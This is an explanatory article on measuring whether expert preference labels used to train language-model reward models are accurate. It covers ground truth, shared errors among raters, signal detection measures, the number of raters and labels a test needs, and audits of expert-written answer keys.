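# Testing expert preference labels against verifiable ground truth

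## What it means for an expert's preference label to be accurate

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human comparisons. A rater reads a question and two model-written answers, then records which answer is better. That record is a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels to train and evaluate models, and for difficult subjects they pay specialists such as doctors, lawyers and scientists to judge the answers. They assume that an expert rater, someone with training or professional standing in the subject, judges more accurately than other people would.

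A preference label can be right or wrong only if some fact, usually called ground truth, makes one answer better than the other. Testing the label requires establishing that fact without relying on the label. Only some of the judgments that go into a label have a ground truth, so its accuracy is harder to test than it sounds.

### How comparisons train a reward model

Few developers publish their labels along with the method that produced them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best open examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company gathered one of them, which has 40,476 comparisons. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and wrote a sentence or two to justify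 their choice. They could search the web but could not consult a language model.

The labels then train a reward model, a model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives A about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. If 70% of raters choose an answer with a fatal error over a sound one, the best-fitting scores put the flawed answer ahead by about 0.85, and further training pushes the language model towards similar answers.

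Developers turn to specialists because a lay rater may not see what is wrong with a fluent answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants without medical expertise could not effectively tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' own. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree from raters of science questions and work experience in software engineering from raters of code. They also observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep hiring specialists despite having the strongest models, and they infer that specialist labels remain valuable. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour to attorneys in October 2026. But such pay reflects what buyers believe about the labels, and the medical study gives them some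 reason for doubt, because its expert participants also found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors'.

### A dosing question with one dangerous answer

Suppose a patient who has been prescribed methotrexate tablets for rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take them. Answer A is short and a little curt. It says to take the dose once a week, always on the same day, and never daily. Answer B is longer and friendlier. It explains what the drug does, lists side effects, encourages the patient to ring the clinic with any worry, and says to take the dose every day with breakfast.

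Answer B's advice to take methotrexate daily could kill the patient. People with autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis take it once a week, and taking the weekly dose every day gives seven times the intended amount. The UK medicines regulator reported in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020) that some of these overdoses had been fatal and that the mistakes occurred at every step of treatment, including prescribing and dispensing. Some cancer regimens do call for daily methotrexate, so the correct schedule depends on the disease. Once the question specifies rheumatoid arthritis, the schedule is a matter of fact, and a rater who prefers B for its dosing advice has made an error.

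Facts can settle only part of the rest of the comparison. They can settle whether the side effects B lists are real, but not whether B's warmth is worth its extra length. How cautious to be is partly a factual question, since someone can measure how often a symptom signals poisoning, but two people who accept the same figure may still disagree about how readily to send a worried patient to a clinic. Even specialists offer no fixed standard for tone. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts in empathic communication each supplied 1,050 ratings. They mostly agreed, but the paper treats their remaining, reasonable disagreements as evidence against using expert ratings as ground truth.

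A preference label reduces all of this to one choice. NVIDIA's guidelines show how, although its raters would have skipped the methotrexate question because the guidelines excluded requests for medical advice. The guidelines rank correctness above clarity, and clarity above length. They reserve the label "much better" for several situations, including when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, and when the two differ greatly in readability. Someone who sees only the label therefore cannot tell whether the worse answer had a dosing error or bad formatting. The written justifications help somewhat. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found vocabulary related to correctness in 49% of them, rising to 62% for science questions, while 31% mentioned length or detail. The count is rough (the correctness list includes "informative" and "understand"),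 but it suggests that a good share of the labels rest at least partly on something other than fact.

Length is hard to separate from quality because the two are often correlated. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human raters picked the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons, about 17 points better than chance. The paper estimates that roughly two thirds of that advantage was associated with length, but cautions against treating this as bias, since a better output may need more words. Reward models can add distortions of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a common failure in which the model scores a vague answer above one with specific technical detail that human raters preferred.

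### Three explanations for a gap between experts and non-experts

Suppose most pharmacists choose answer A and most lay raters choose answer B. The obvious explanation is that the pharmacists are more accurate because they noticed the word "daily" and knew what it meant.

The pharmacists might still prefer A if the schedule in B were corrected so that both answers said "weekly". They may think a patient needs one instruction that is impossible to misread, while the lay raters value the explanation and the kindness. Both groups would have the facts right but weigh them differently. Experts can also disagree with one another in this way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists did so over model answers about mental health.

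Experts may also share a professional habit that is wrong. Pape, Meissnitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Severe anaphylactic reaction to contrast agent*, showed 95 hospital doctors a video of an actor simulating a violent allergic reaction during a scan. All 95 made the correct diagnosis. International guidelines call for adrenaline into the thigh muscle as the first treatment, and 32 of the doctors chose it. Another 53 would have started with an antihistamine, a corticosteroid or both. More senior doctors did worse, with 21% of the board-certified doctors choosing correctly, against 49% of the residents. Pape and colleagues suspect that doctors forget the procedure because they so rarely need it, so "habit" may not be quite the right word. The doctors also named a treatment rather than comparing two written answers, but a doctor who would start with an antihistamine has a reason to prefer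 a model's answer that recommends one.

The labels cannot distinguish these explanations, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take 100 pairs, each with one expert label and one non-expert label, and suppose that the two raters pick the same answer in 70 pairs and different answers in 30. The expertise advantage is expert accuracy minus non-expert accuracy on the same items. Wherever the two labels match, both raters are right or both are wrong, so those 70 pairs cancel out and everything depends on the other 30:

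- If ground truth favours the expert in all 30, the expertise advantage is 30 percentage points.
- If the 30 pairs differ only in tone, they have no correct label and drop out of the calculation, which leaves an advantage of zero on the rest.
- If the experts share a mistaken habit that decides all 30, the advantage is minus 30 points.

The labels are the same in every case. The rate of disagreement limits how large the advantage in accuracy can be, but showing which side has that advantage requires other evidence.

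### Why agreement is not accuracy

When ground truth is hard to get, people who buy or publish labels usually report agreement, which is how often raters give the same label. Suppose five lay raters compare the original two methotrexate answers, and all of them assume that people take tablets every day.

| Rater | Label | Reason | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B better | Explains the drug | A better |
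| 2 | B better | Lists side effects | A better |
| 3 | B much better | More thorough | A better |
| 4 | B better | Kinder to the patient | A better |
| 5 | B better | Easier to follow | A better |

All five raters pick the wrong answer as better, so their agreement is 100% and their accuracy is zero. They have made a shared error, which is a mistake that several people make for the same reason. Adding a sixth rater with the same belief would only make the result look more certain.

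Suppose Rater 5 were instead a pharmacist who marked A "much better". Wang and colleagues keep only the three labels that lie closest together, so they would drop the pharmacist's label and record the pair as a win for B. The procedure is sensibly meant to remove careless labels. It also contributes to the dataset's high agreement score of 0.89 (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), as Wang and colleagues say themselves. The score therefore measures agreement only among the labels that survived the filter, and we can't tell from it whether the filter removed a mistake or the only correct answer.

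Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that high agreement can hide shallow or mistaken labels in educational data. In one of their examples, pairs of experts labelled texts as factually consistent or not, and their agreement score rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after they discussed their disagreements. The discussion may well have corrected errors, but the score would also have risen if the more persuasive expert had won the other over.

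A panel of experts can have the same problem. If five doctors were drawn at random from the 95 whom Pape and colleagues interviewed, the chance that at least three would have chosen a wrong first treatment is nearly four in five, and the chance that all five would have is about one in eight. A majority vote helps when most raters are right and their mistakes are independent, but adding voters makes a wrong result more likely if most raters are wrong.

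An expert's confidence doesn't show that their label is accurate either. In *Treatment of anaphylaxis from general practitioners and specialists*, Kakleas and Farooque (2018) questioned 86 general practitioners and specialist trainees, and 63% said they were confident about treating anaphylaxis. Although 83% would have used adrenaline first, 79% would have given the wrong adult dose. Doctors like these could recognise the right drug in a model's answer but miss that the dose was wrong.

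### Between-person and within-person error

Raters also go wrong separately, and it matters whether they do so consistently. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing to describe this. For rater i, item j and occasion t, they write the label as

Y(i,j,t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i,j,t)

where μ is the true label, β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the rater's stable tendency and σ is a passing slip. Chew and colleagues call ρ between-person error, and expertise is their leading example: shown a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures on two occasions, a rater with medical knowledge marks it true both times and a rater without it marks it false both times. The slip, σ, is within-person error. A pharmacist who knows perfectly well that methotrexate is a weekly drug may miss the word "daily"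 at the end of a long shift and catch it the next morning.

Within-person error can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed preference and every label had the same independent chance of contradicting it, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that about one label in five was wrong (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). This estimate is rough because some people may have changed their minds or switched to a tie. The comparisons also concerned personal preference, and labels might well be more consistent for pairs that contain a plain factual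 error.

Experts' advantage over non-experts is a difference in between-person error, but a single label from each rater mixes that error with passing slips. Collecting repeated labels from each rater averages out the slips but doesn't remove a stable tendency. Adding raters doesn't remove it either if they all come from a pool with the same tendency.

Chew and colleagues add a further term, δ(i,j), for tasks in which raters can hold different but defensible views of the correct label. It corresponds to experts who weigh the same facts differently. Estimating it separately from error depends on what one counts as truth, and this choice changed the results in their own data, in which four people had labelled 500 items by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, differences between items were larger than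 differences between labellers (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they counted only the labels that people later rejected on reviewing their own work, differences between labellers were larger (1.19, against 0.05 for items). Under the consensus definition, the five raters in the table above would have made no errors. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that raters may form a cluster because they share a rule of thumb or because specialists have knowledge that novices lack, and that the statistical pattern can be the same in both cases.

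Deciding between conflicting labels requires evidence from outside them, and tests of expert raters draw it from three sources. With planted errors, a researcher inserts a mistake into a sound answer, such as "daily" for "weekly", and records which raters find it. With known answers, the researcher compares each label with an answer key, such as the regulator's weekly schedule, though keys contain errors too. With resolved outcomes, the researcher waits for a later event or measurement to show which judgment was right, such as whether a patient developed the complication that one answer predicted.

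## Setting up a comparison that can measure an expertise advantage

How to interpret a gap between expert and non-expert accuracy depends on decisions the researcher makes before labeling begins, whichever source supplies the correct labels. A 15-point gap may reflect the experts' knowledge or an extra half hour they had for each question. The table lists these decisions in the order they come up, with mistakes that make the expertise advantage look larger or smaller than it is.

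| Decision | Makes the advantage look larger | Makes it look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A key that records experts' tastes as facts | Pairs with no correct label |
| Comparison group | Bored or careless non-experts | Trainees who count as non-experts |
| Items | Pairs kept because non-experts failed them | Pairs outside the experts' subfield, or too easy for anyone to fail |
| Time, pay and tools | Web search for the experts only | A minute per pair for experts and an hour for non-experts |
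| Blinding | Referees who know which label an expert gave | Model names beside the answers |
| Analysis | Dropping hasty raters from the expert group only | Setting one expert against a majority vote of non-experts |

### The claim and the comparison group

The claim "pharmacists are better raters" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the judgment or the comparison group. A researcher could test whether pharmacists choose the answer without a dosing error more often than graduates with web search do.

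The question put to raters has to match the claim being tested. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between model answers by at least 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The model ranked highest on preference failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, while the model ranked eleventh of twelve failed in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same questions, so these figures can't be used to rank them for safety. But length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own accuracy and harmlessness scores did. If a test asks "Which answer is better?" and marks the replies against a factual key, it will count some doctors as having missed errors they saw but chose to tolerate.

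Asking which answer contains the more serious factual error avoids this and measures how well experts can spot errors. But developers buy overall preferences, so they also need to know whether the errors experts spot change their preference labels. Annotators can answer both questions, giving their overall preference first so that the factual question doesn't influence it.

The choice of comparison group determines which advantage is measured. If doctors do better than bored online workers, the gap may be mostly due to effort. For a developer deciding whom to hire, the useful comparison is with the people it would otherwise hire, who are often able graduates who can search the web. Medical students are a poor substitute for these graduates because they already have some of the training whose value is being tested.

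Experts should also be matched to the items they judge. A cardiologist who judges answers about eczema may do little better than a skilled non-expert, and averaging those labels with labels on heart disease hides whatever advantage the cardiologist has. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers to guess, from a short summary of the idea, which of four tiers of journal had published each of 120 management papers. Every rater also reported how familiar the topic was on a five-point scale, which lets a researcher check whether an expert group's errors cluster in subjects its members don't know.

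### Choosing the items

Choosing items because non-experts fail them can make experts appear to have an advantage they don't have. Suppose a researcher has 200 equally hard pairs, and experts and non-experts each have a 70% chance of labeling any pair correctly. Three non-experts label every pair, and the researcher keeps the 43 or so that at least two of them got wrong. Because of this selection, the three non-experts were right only 29% of the time on the remaining pairs. Experts who now label those pairs will still score about 70%, as would new non-experts, but comparing the experts with the original three shows a lead of 41 points.

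Real items differ in difficulty, so some of the selected pairs would also be hard for new non-experts. But the result would still describe the pairs on which expertise helps most, rather than the pairs a developer sends out for labelling. Selecting questions that non-experts fail is useful for building a hard exam, such as the GPQA science questions, but to measure the gap, items must be chosen before either group answers them.

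Other selections of items can hide an advantage. If both groups score 98%, the items are too easy to reveal a difference between them. If 40% of the pairs differ only in tone and the answer key labels them arbitrarily, a 15-point advantage on the other, factual pairs shrinks to 9 points overall.

If the correct answer is usually longer, a rater can score well by picking the longer answer without reading either. A researcher can make the correct answer the shorter one in half the pairs, and can also report the score a rater would get by always picking the longer answer.

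### Time, pay, tools and blinding

*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of questions with several correct options each, clearly states the conditions of its human comparison. The participants were non-experts from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They earned $0.84 per question and had to spend at least two minutes on each. They could look up unfamiliar terms on Google or Wikipedia but could not consult other people or language models. Paying per question rewarded speed, since a worker who stopped at two minutes earned about $25 an hour and one who searched for ten minutes earned about $5.

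Banning language models matters because if a non-expert pastes both answers into a chatbot, the resulting label reflects the chatbot's judgment instead of the non-expert's. The ban is hard to enforce online, and supervised sessions are the most reliable way to enforce it.

Whether the two groups should work under equal conditions depends on the claim being tested. Giving both the same time, pay and tools isolates the effect of expert knowledge. A developer may care more about a realistic comparison, in which specialists label at their usual pace and non-experts get as much time as the same budget allows. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can produce opposite results. A report misleads readers when it presents a result from one as a result from the other, as when experts rush through a pair in a minute, non-experts get an hour, and the report concludes that expertise adds nothing.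 Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. The standard covers comparisons of people with models, but the same details would let readers spot unequal conditions in a comparison between two groups of people.

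Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, because a non-expert who sees a famous model's name can pick its answer on reputation and be right without judging the content. Elhassan and colleagues hid the models' identities and randomised the order of the comparisons. Shuffling which answer appears first also matters, since some raters favour one side of the screen whatever the content.

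Blinding should also cover whoever settles disputes about the correct label, because a referee who knows that a label came from a professor may give it the benefit of the doubt. Mixing test pairs into ordinary work also helps, since raters who know they are being tested may take more care than usual.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who has already seen the results can usually find a defensible analysis that widens or narrows the gap between experts and non-experts. Writing down the analysis plan beforehand prevents this. The plan should cover the main measure, the rules for excluding raters, the treatment of ties and skipped items, and any subgroups.

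Gong and colleagues compared experts with junior researchers as raters of summaries. In describing the junior researchers, they report excluding anyone who spent less than a minute per summary. Such a rule has to apply to both groups, or one side keeps its hasty raters. They also left out summaries on which a panel's vote was tied. Ties probably fall mostly on hard items, so dropping them tends to make a panel look better, and small panels tie more often. Each summary had about 3 expert ratings and 21 junior ones. Because a larger panel gains more from voting, they also compared expert and junior panels of equal size, drawing them at random 5,000 times.

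### Why judging a pair differs from answering from scratch

Exam results are much easier to find than tests of preference labels, but they are an imperfect substitute because an exam usually asks people to produce an answer, while a preference label asks them to choose between two. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which concerns models as judges, likens choosing between answers to a multiple-choice exam and producing one to a free-response exam. People who can produce the right answer can usually recognise it, but people who could not have produced it may still choose it by luck, by elimination, or because the pair shows them what to check. For example, someone who reads "once a week, never daily" beside "every day with breakfast" knows to look up the correct frequency.

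Luck alone changes the size of the gap. If a rater knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, accuracy on pairs is

p = k + (1 − k)/2

Experts who know 70% of the answers would score 85% on pairs, and non-experts who know 40% would score 70%, so a 30-point gap on a free-response exam becomes a 15-point gap in label accuracy.

The pair format can also make people do worse than guessing. A rater who doesn't know the methotrexate schedule may choose the longer, kinder answer. On pairs where that answer is wrong, non-experts could score far below 50%, and the gap between their labels and experts' could be wider than you would expect from any exam. Because the format can widen or narrow the gap, a test of expert labels should use the same format as the labels themselves, including the guidelines and rating scale.

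### Accuracy, hit rate and d′

An accuracy figure needs to be compared with its chance floor, the expected score from random guessing. With m options and one correct, the floor is 1/m, so it is 50% for a pair. In the study by Gong and colleagues, the editors' pooled votes placed 41.6% of summaries in the correct tier out of four. That is above the 25% floor, but the same score on pairs would be below chance.

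Some tests show raters one answer at a time and ask whether it contains an error. Accuracy on these tests depends on both the hit rate, H, which is the share of flawed answers that a rater flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of sound answers that the rater flags. A rater can raise H simply by flagging more answers, but this also raises F.

Raw differences between groups are hard to interpret. In *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), two physicians and two medical students reviewed the labels on 88 questions about battlefield medicine. The students accepted 23 of the 30 labels that at least one physician had questioned. The students may have missed real errors, or the physicians may have been more likely to question correct labels.

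Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the readiness to say "yes". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the idea. Each item gives the rater an impression, here of how flawed an answer seems. Flawed answers seem worse on average, but impressions vary and the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

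d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z is the inverse normal function. It takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the curve lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. A d′ of zero means the rater can't tell flawed answers from sound ones.

Georgeson's *Sensitivity and Bias* gives an invented case in which two readers of X-rays are equally accurate but differ in sensitivity. Doctors flag 80% of X-rays that contain a tumour and 20% of those that don't. A machine flags 98% and 38%. Both are right 80% of the time when half the X-rays contain tumours, but the doctors' d′ is 1.68 and the machine's is 2.36. The machine separates the two kinds of X-ray better, but it flags so many without tumours that its accuracy is no higher.

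With a pair, the rater compares two impressions and picks the better one. The average difference between them is still d′, but subtracting one noisy impression from another gives a result that is noisier by a factor of √2. The chance of a correct choice is therefore the share of a bell curve that lies below d′/√2, and turning this round gives

d′ = √2 · z(p)

where p is accuracy on pairs. An accuracy of 85% gives a d′ of about 1.47, and 70% gives 0.74. By this measure the experts are about twice as sensitive as the non-experts.

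By the same formula, Georgeson's doctors, with their d′ of 1.68, would choose correctly in about 88% of pairs, compared with 80% when they judge one X-ray at a time. A researcher who tested experts on pairs and equally able non-experts on single answers would therefore find an 8-point advantage that came entirely from the difference in format.

If raters tend to favour one side of the screen, d′ for pairs has to be calculated from both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate, H, is how often a rater picks the first answer when it is correct, and the false-alarm rate, F, is how often the rater picks it when it is wrong. The formula is d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2. A rater who is right 95% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 75% when it comes second has a d′ of 1.64, compared with the 1.47 calculated from their 85% average. Perfect scores need an adjustment because z(1)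 is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common one, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each type, before calculating the rates.

Accuracy should probably remain the main result, since a reward model trains on the labels, including their errors, and not on the raters' sensitivity. The d′ measure is useful for comparing results across formats and levels of difficulty. Leads of 98% over 95% and 53% over 50% are both 3 points, but in d′ the first is 0.58 and the second about 0.11. The calculation assumes independent impressions that follow bell curves of equal spread, but impressions of two answers to the same question may not be independent, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight.

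### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose experts are right 80% of the time and non-experts 70%. Using the conventional 5% significance level, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% "power") needs the following number of labels from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants come from the significance level and the power. With 0.8 and 0.7, the formula becomes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 independent judgments per group. Detecting a 15-point advantage (85% against 70%) takes about 118 per group, while detecting a 5-point advantage (80% against 75%) takes nearly 1,100. A test that finds no significant gap may therefore have had too few judgments to detect one.

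Giving both groups the same items prevents either from getting an easier set, and it can also reduce the number of labels needed. McNemar's test, which Gong and colleagues used, uses only the items that one side got right and the other got wrong, because the rest add nothing to the gap. Suppose only the expert is right on 15% of pairs, only the non-expert is right on 5%, and both are right or both wrong on the other 80%. The gap is still 10 points, but about 155 pairs are enough to detect it. This reduction depends on the two groups finding the same items hard. If their errors were unrelated, the test would need about as many pairs as before.

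All these figures assume independent judgments, and real labels come in clusters. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses a standard adjustment called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments in a cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The paper had 480 items built from ten medical questions, 48 to a question. With ρ at only 0.05, the design effect is 3.35, so the 480 items carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. Someone who writes 48 variations on the methotrexate question has learned a lot about methotrexate and not much about pharmacists.

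Labels cluster by rater in the same way, because some experts are better than others. A ρ of 0.05 corresponds here to individual accuracies that vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Applying the design effect to the 290 judgments gives these requirements for each group:

| Pairs per rater | Labels needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 421 | 43 |
| 30 | 711 | 24 |
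| 100 | 1,726 | 18 |

The required number of raters never falls below 15, however many pairs each person labels. Three experts who label 100 pairs each produce 300 labels, but those carry only about as much information as 50 independent ones. The need for more raters is a problem because specialists are scarce. Gong and colleagues say that their 48 editors and board members were as many as they could recruit.

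In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own study and found that a small panel of raters can be badly misleading. Three Bangla speakers had rated emoji summaries by eight models for 290 sentences, which gave 6,960 ratings. The usual analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When they treated the three speakers as a sample of the people who might have done the rating, none of the 28 differences remained significant. They calculate that a reliable ranking would have required 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of sentences would have been enough. The same calculation applies to questions of fact, although raters probably differ less on those than on emoji summaries, which are largely a matter of taste.

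The problem also affects larger panels. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real labels to simulate comparisons between two models. On a dataset of social media comments, 500 labels appeared to be enough to detect a difference in accuracy when the analysis ignored which rater had given which label. When the analysis accounted for raters labelling comments in batches, the comparison needed 2,500 labels.

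### How many non-experts one expert is worth

An advantage of 15 points sounds large, but a developer can buy several non-expert labels for each pair and take the majority. If each of three raters is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case in which all three raters are right, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly two can be. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. A panel of five such raters reaches 84% and a panel of seven reaches 87%, so it takes between five and seven of them to match one expert at 85%. PYMNTS found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour. At that rate, a panel that worked as fast as the attorney would be cheaper if each member earned less than about $80 an hour on a panel of five, or $57 on a panel of seven.

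Shared errors can eliminate this saving. Suppose the non-experts all hold a wrong belief that decides 20% of the pairs, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each still scores 70% overall, but a majority vote now reaches only 77% with three of them, 79% with five and 79.5% with seven. Because they are all wrong on the same fifth of the pairs, no number of them can get past 80% or match the expert, who still scores 85%.

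Raters are likely to share some errors because items differ in difficulty. Chew and colleagues give the example of two raters with different backgrounds who both mark the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression as unverifiable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, in real labels, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts over which language models disagreed, and agreement between non-experts fell similarly. A calculation that treats every item as equally hard will therefore overestimate the accuracy of majority voting, although disagreement on the same texts doesn't prove that people made the same mistakes. A direct check is to collect seven or more non-expert labels on each known-answer item and plot the majority's accuracy against panel size. If the curve flattens below the experts' accuracy, hiring more non-experts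 won't close the gap.

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known attempt to count how many non-experts equal an expert. Snow and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already labelled. In one task, ten workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were, producing 7,000 labels for $2. Snow and colleagues averaged the workers' ratings and measured how closely the averages tracked the experts' ratings. On average, four workers matched one expert. Anger, disgust and sadness took two workers, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten fell slightly short.

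They also gave more weight to workers who had done well on items with known labels. Compared with simple voting, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4% on putting events in order. In the simplest version of the method, a rater with accuracy p has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). An expert with 85% accuracy then narrowly outvotes two non-experts with 70% accuracy but loses to three. The weights assume that raters' errors are independent, so they don't correct for mistakes that come from shared beliefs.

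People have used the figure of four workers per expert well beyond what its evidence supports. Any fluent reader can tell that a headline is sad, so the workers already had most of the knowledge the task required. The result was different when researchers at Loughborough University asked research mathematicians, and postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16, to compare pieces of mathematical work. The postgraduates' judgments were unreliable, and the scores based on them correlated only modestly with the mathematicians' scores.

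Snow and colleagues also measured agreement with expert labels, which measures accuracy only if the experts were right. In a task about the meaning of the word "president", the majority of workers disagreed with the recorded label on one of 177 examples. The sentence was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, but the label described him as the head of a company. The workers voted nine to one against that label, and their correct answer was scored as an error.

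## Checking that the answer key is right

Researchers usually get an answer key by asking experts. A specialist writes a question and its answer, a colleague or two confirm it, and the researcher scores other specialists by how often their answers match. This is circular because, if a whole profession holds a mistaken belief, the author, the reviewers and the experts being tested are all likely to hold it. The key then records the mistake as the right answer, and experts who repeat it are scored as accurate.

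Pape and colleagues tested hospital doctors on anaphylaxis and found that most would have started with an antihistamine or a corticosteroid instead of the adrenaline that guidelines call for. If a few of these doctors wrote the answer key for a question about first treatment, and a few more confirmed it, the recorded answer could easily be an antihistamine. Their colleagues would then score well, while a lay rater who had looked up the guidelines would be marked wrong.

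### How a faulty key distorts the expertise advantage

Suppose each test item has two possible answers and the key is wrong on 10% of the items. The effect on the measured advantage depends on whether the experts are wrong on the same items.

If their mistakes have nothing to do with the key's, a rater scores a point either by being right where the key is right or by being wrong where the key is wrong. For a rater with true accuracy a and a key with error rate e, the measured accuracy is

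m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the answer key is wrong on a random 10% of two-option items, experts who are truly right on 90% of items score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and non-experts who are right on 75% score 70%. Experts lose more because they have more correct answers that can be marked wrong. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. In general, a key with error rate e multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e.

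Now the experts are assumed to give the same wrong answer as the key whenever the key is wrong, and to be right on 90% of the items where the key is correct. Their true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, but their measured accuracy is 91% because they also get credit for matching the key's errors on the other 10% of items. The non-experts perform as before.

| Experts' errors | | Experts | Non-experts | Advantage |
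|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the key's | True | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| | Measured | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| Shared with the key | True | 81% | 75% | 6 points |
| | Measured | 91% | 70% | 21 points |

The key reverses both groups' scores on wrongly keyed items, so the test understates the experts' advantage if they do better than non-experts on those items and overstates it if they do worse. With these figures, the test overstates the advantage once experts repeat more than a quarter of the key's errors. It can even rank the less accurate group higher. Skilled non-experts with a true accuracy of 85% would be 4 points more accurate than experts who share all the key's errors, but would appear 13 points less accurate.

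A researcher who knows the key's error rate can try to undo the damage by solving the formula for a:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

This recovers the correct 90% and 75% when the errors are unrelated. When the experts share the key's errors, it turns their 91% into 101%, an impossible result that shows the assumption of unrelated errors has failed. A perfect rater can score only 90% against a key that is wrong on a tenth of its items, so a group that scores higher either repeated some of the key's mistakes or, in a small test, got lucky. A score below 90% doesn't rule out shared mistakes, since a group can repeat many of the key's mistakes and also make plenty of its own.

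Pairs with no correct label shrink a measured advantage less than errors in the answer key do. A 15-point advantage falls to 13.5 points if 10% of the items have no correct label, and to 12 points if the key is wrong on 10% of them.

### What audits of expert-written exams have found

Audits suggest that the answer keys for the hardest exams have error rates above 10%, even though experts wrote and reviewed the keys. Developers use these exams to measure AI models, but they are also an obvious source of known-answer items for testing human raters.

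*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a final set of 2,500 questions that specialists in many subjects wrote to be very difficult for language models. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the answers to the chemistry and biology questions without images against published literature. It judged that about 29% of these questions had incorrect or misleading answers.

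The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, got lower figures. They audited two rounds of 200 questions and reported an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. For biology, chemistry and health the rate was 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to make a question disputed. Disagreement doesn't always mean the answer key is wrong, because the dissenter may be the one who is mistaken.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and worked solution separately. Several AI models then made eight attempts at each question. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and passed 668 questions as sound. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The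 Alibaba team could not establish whether the remaining 689 were valid.

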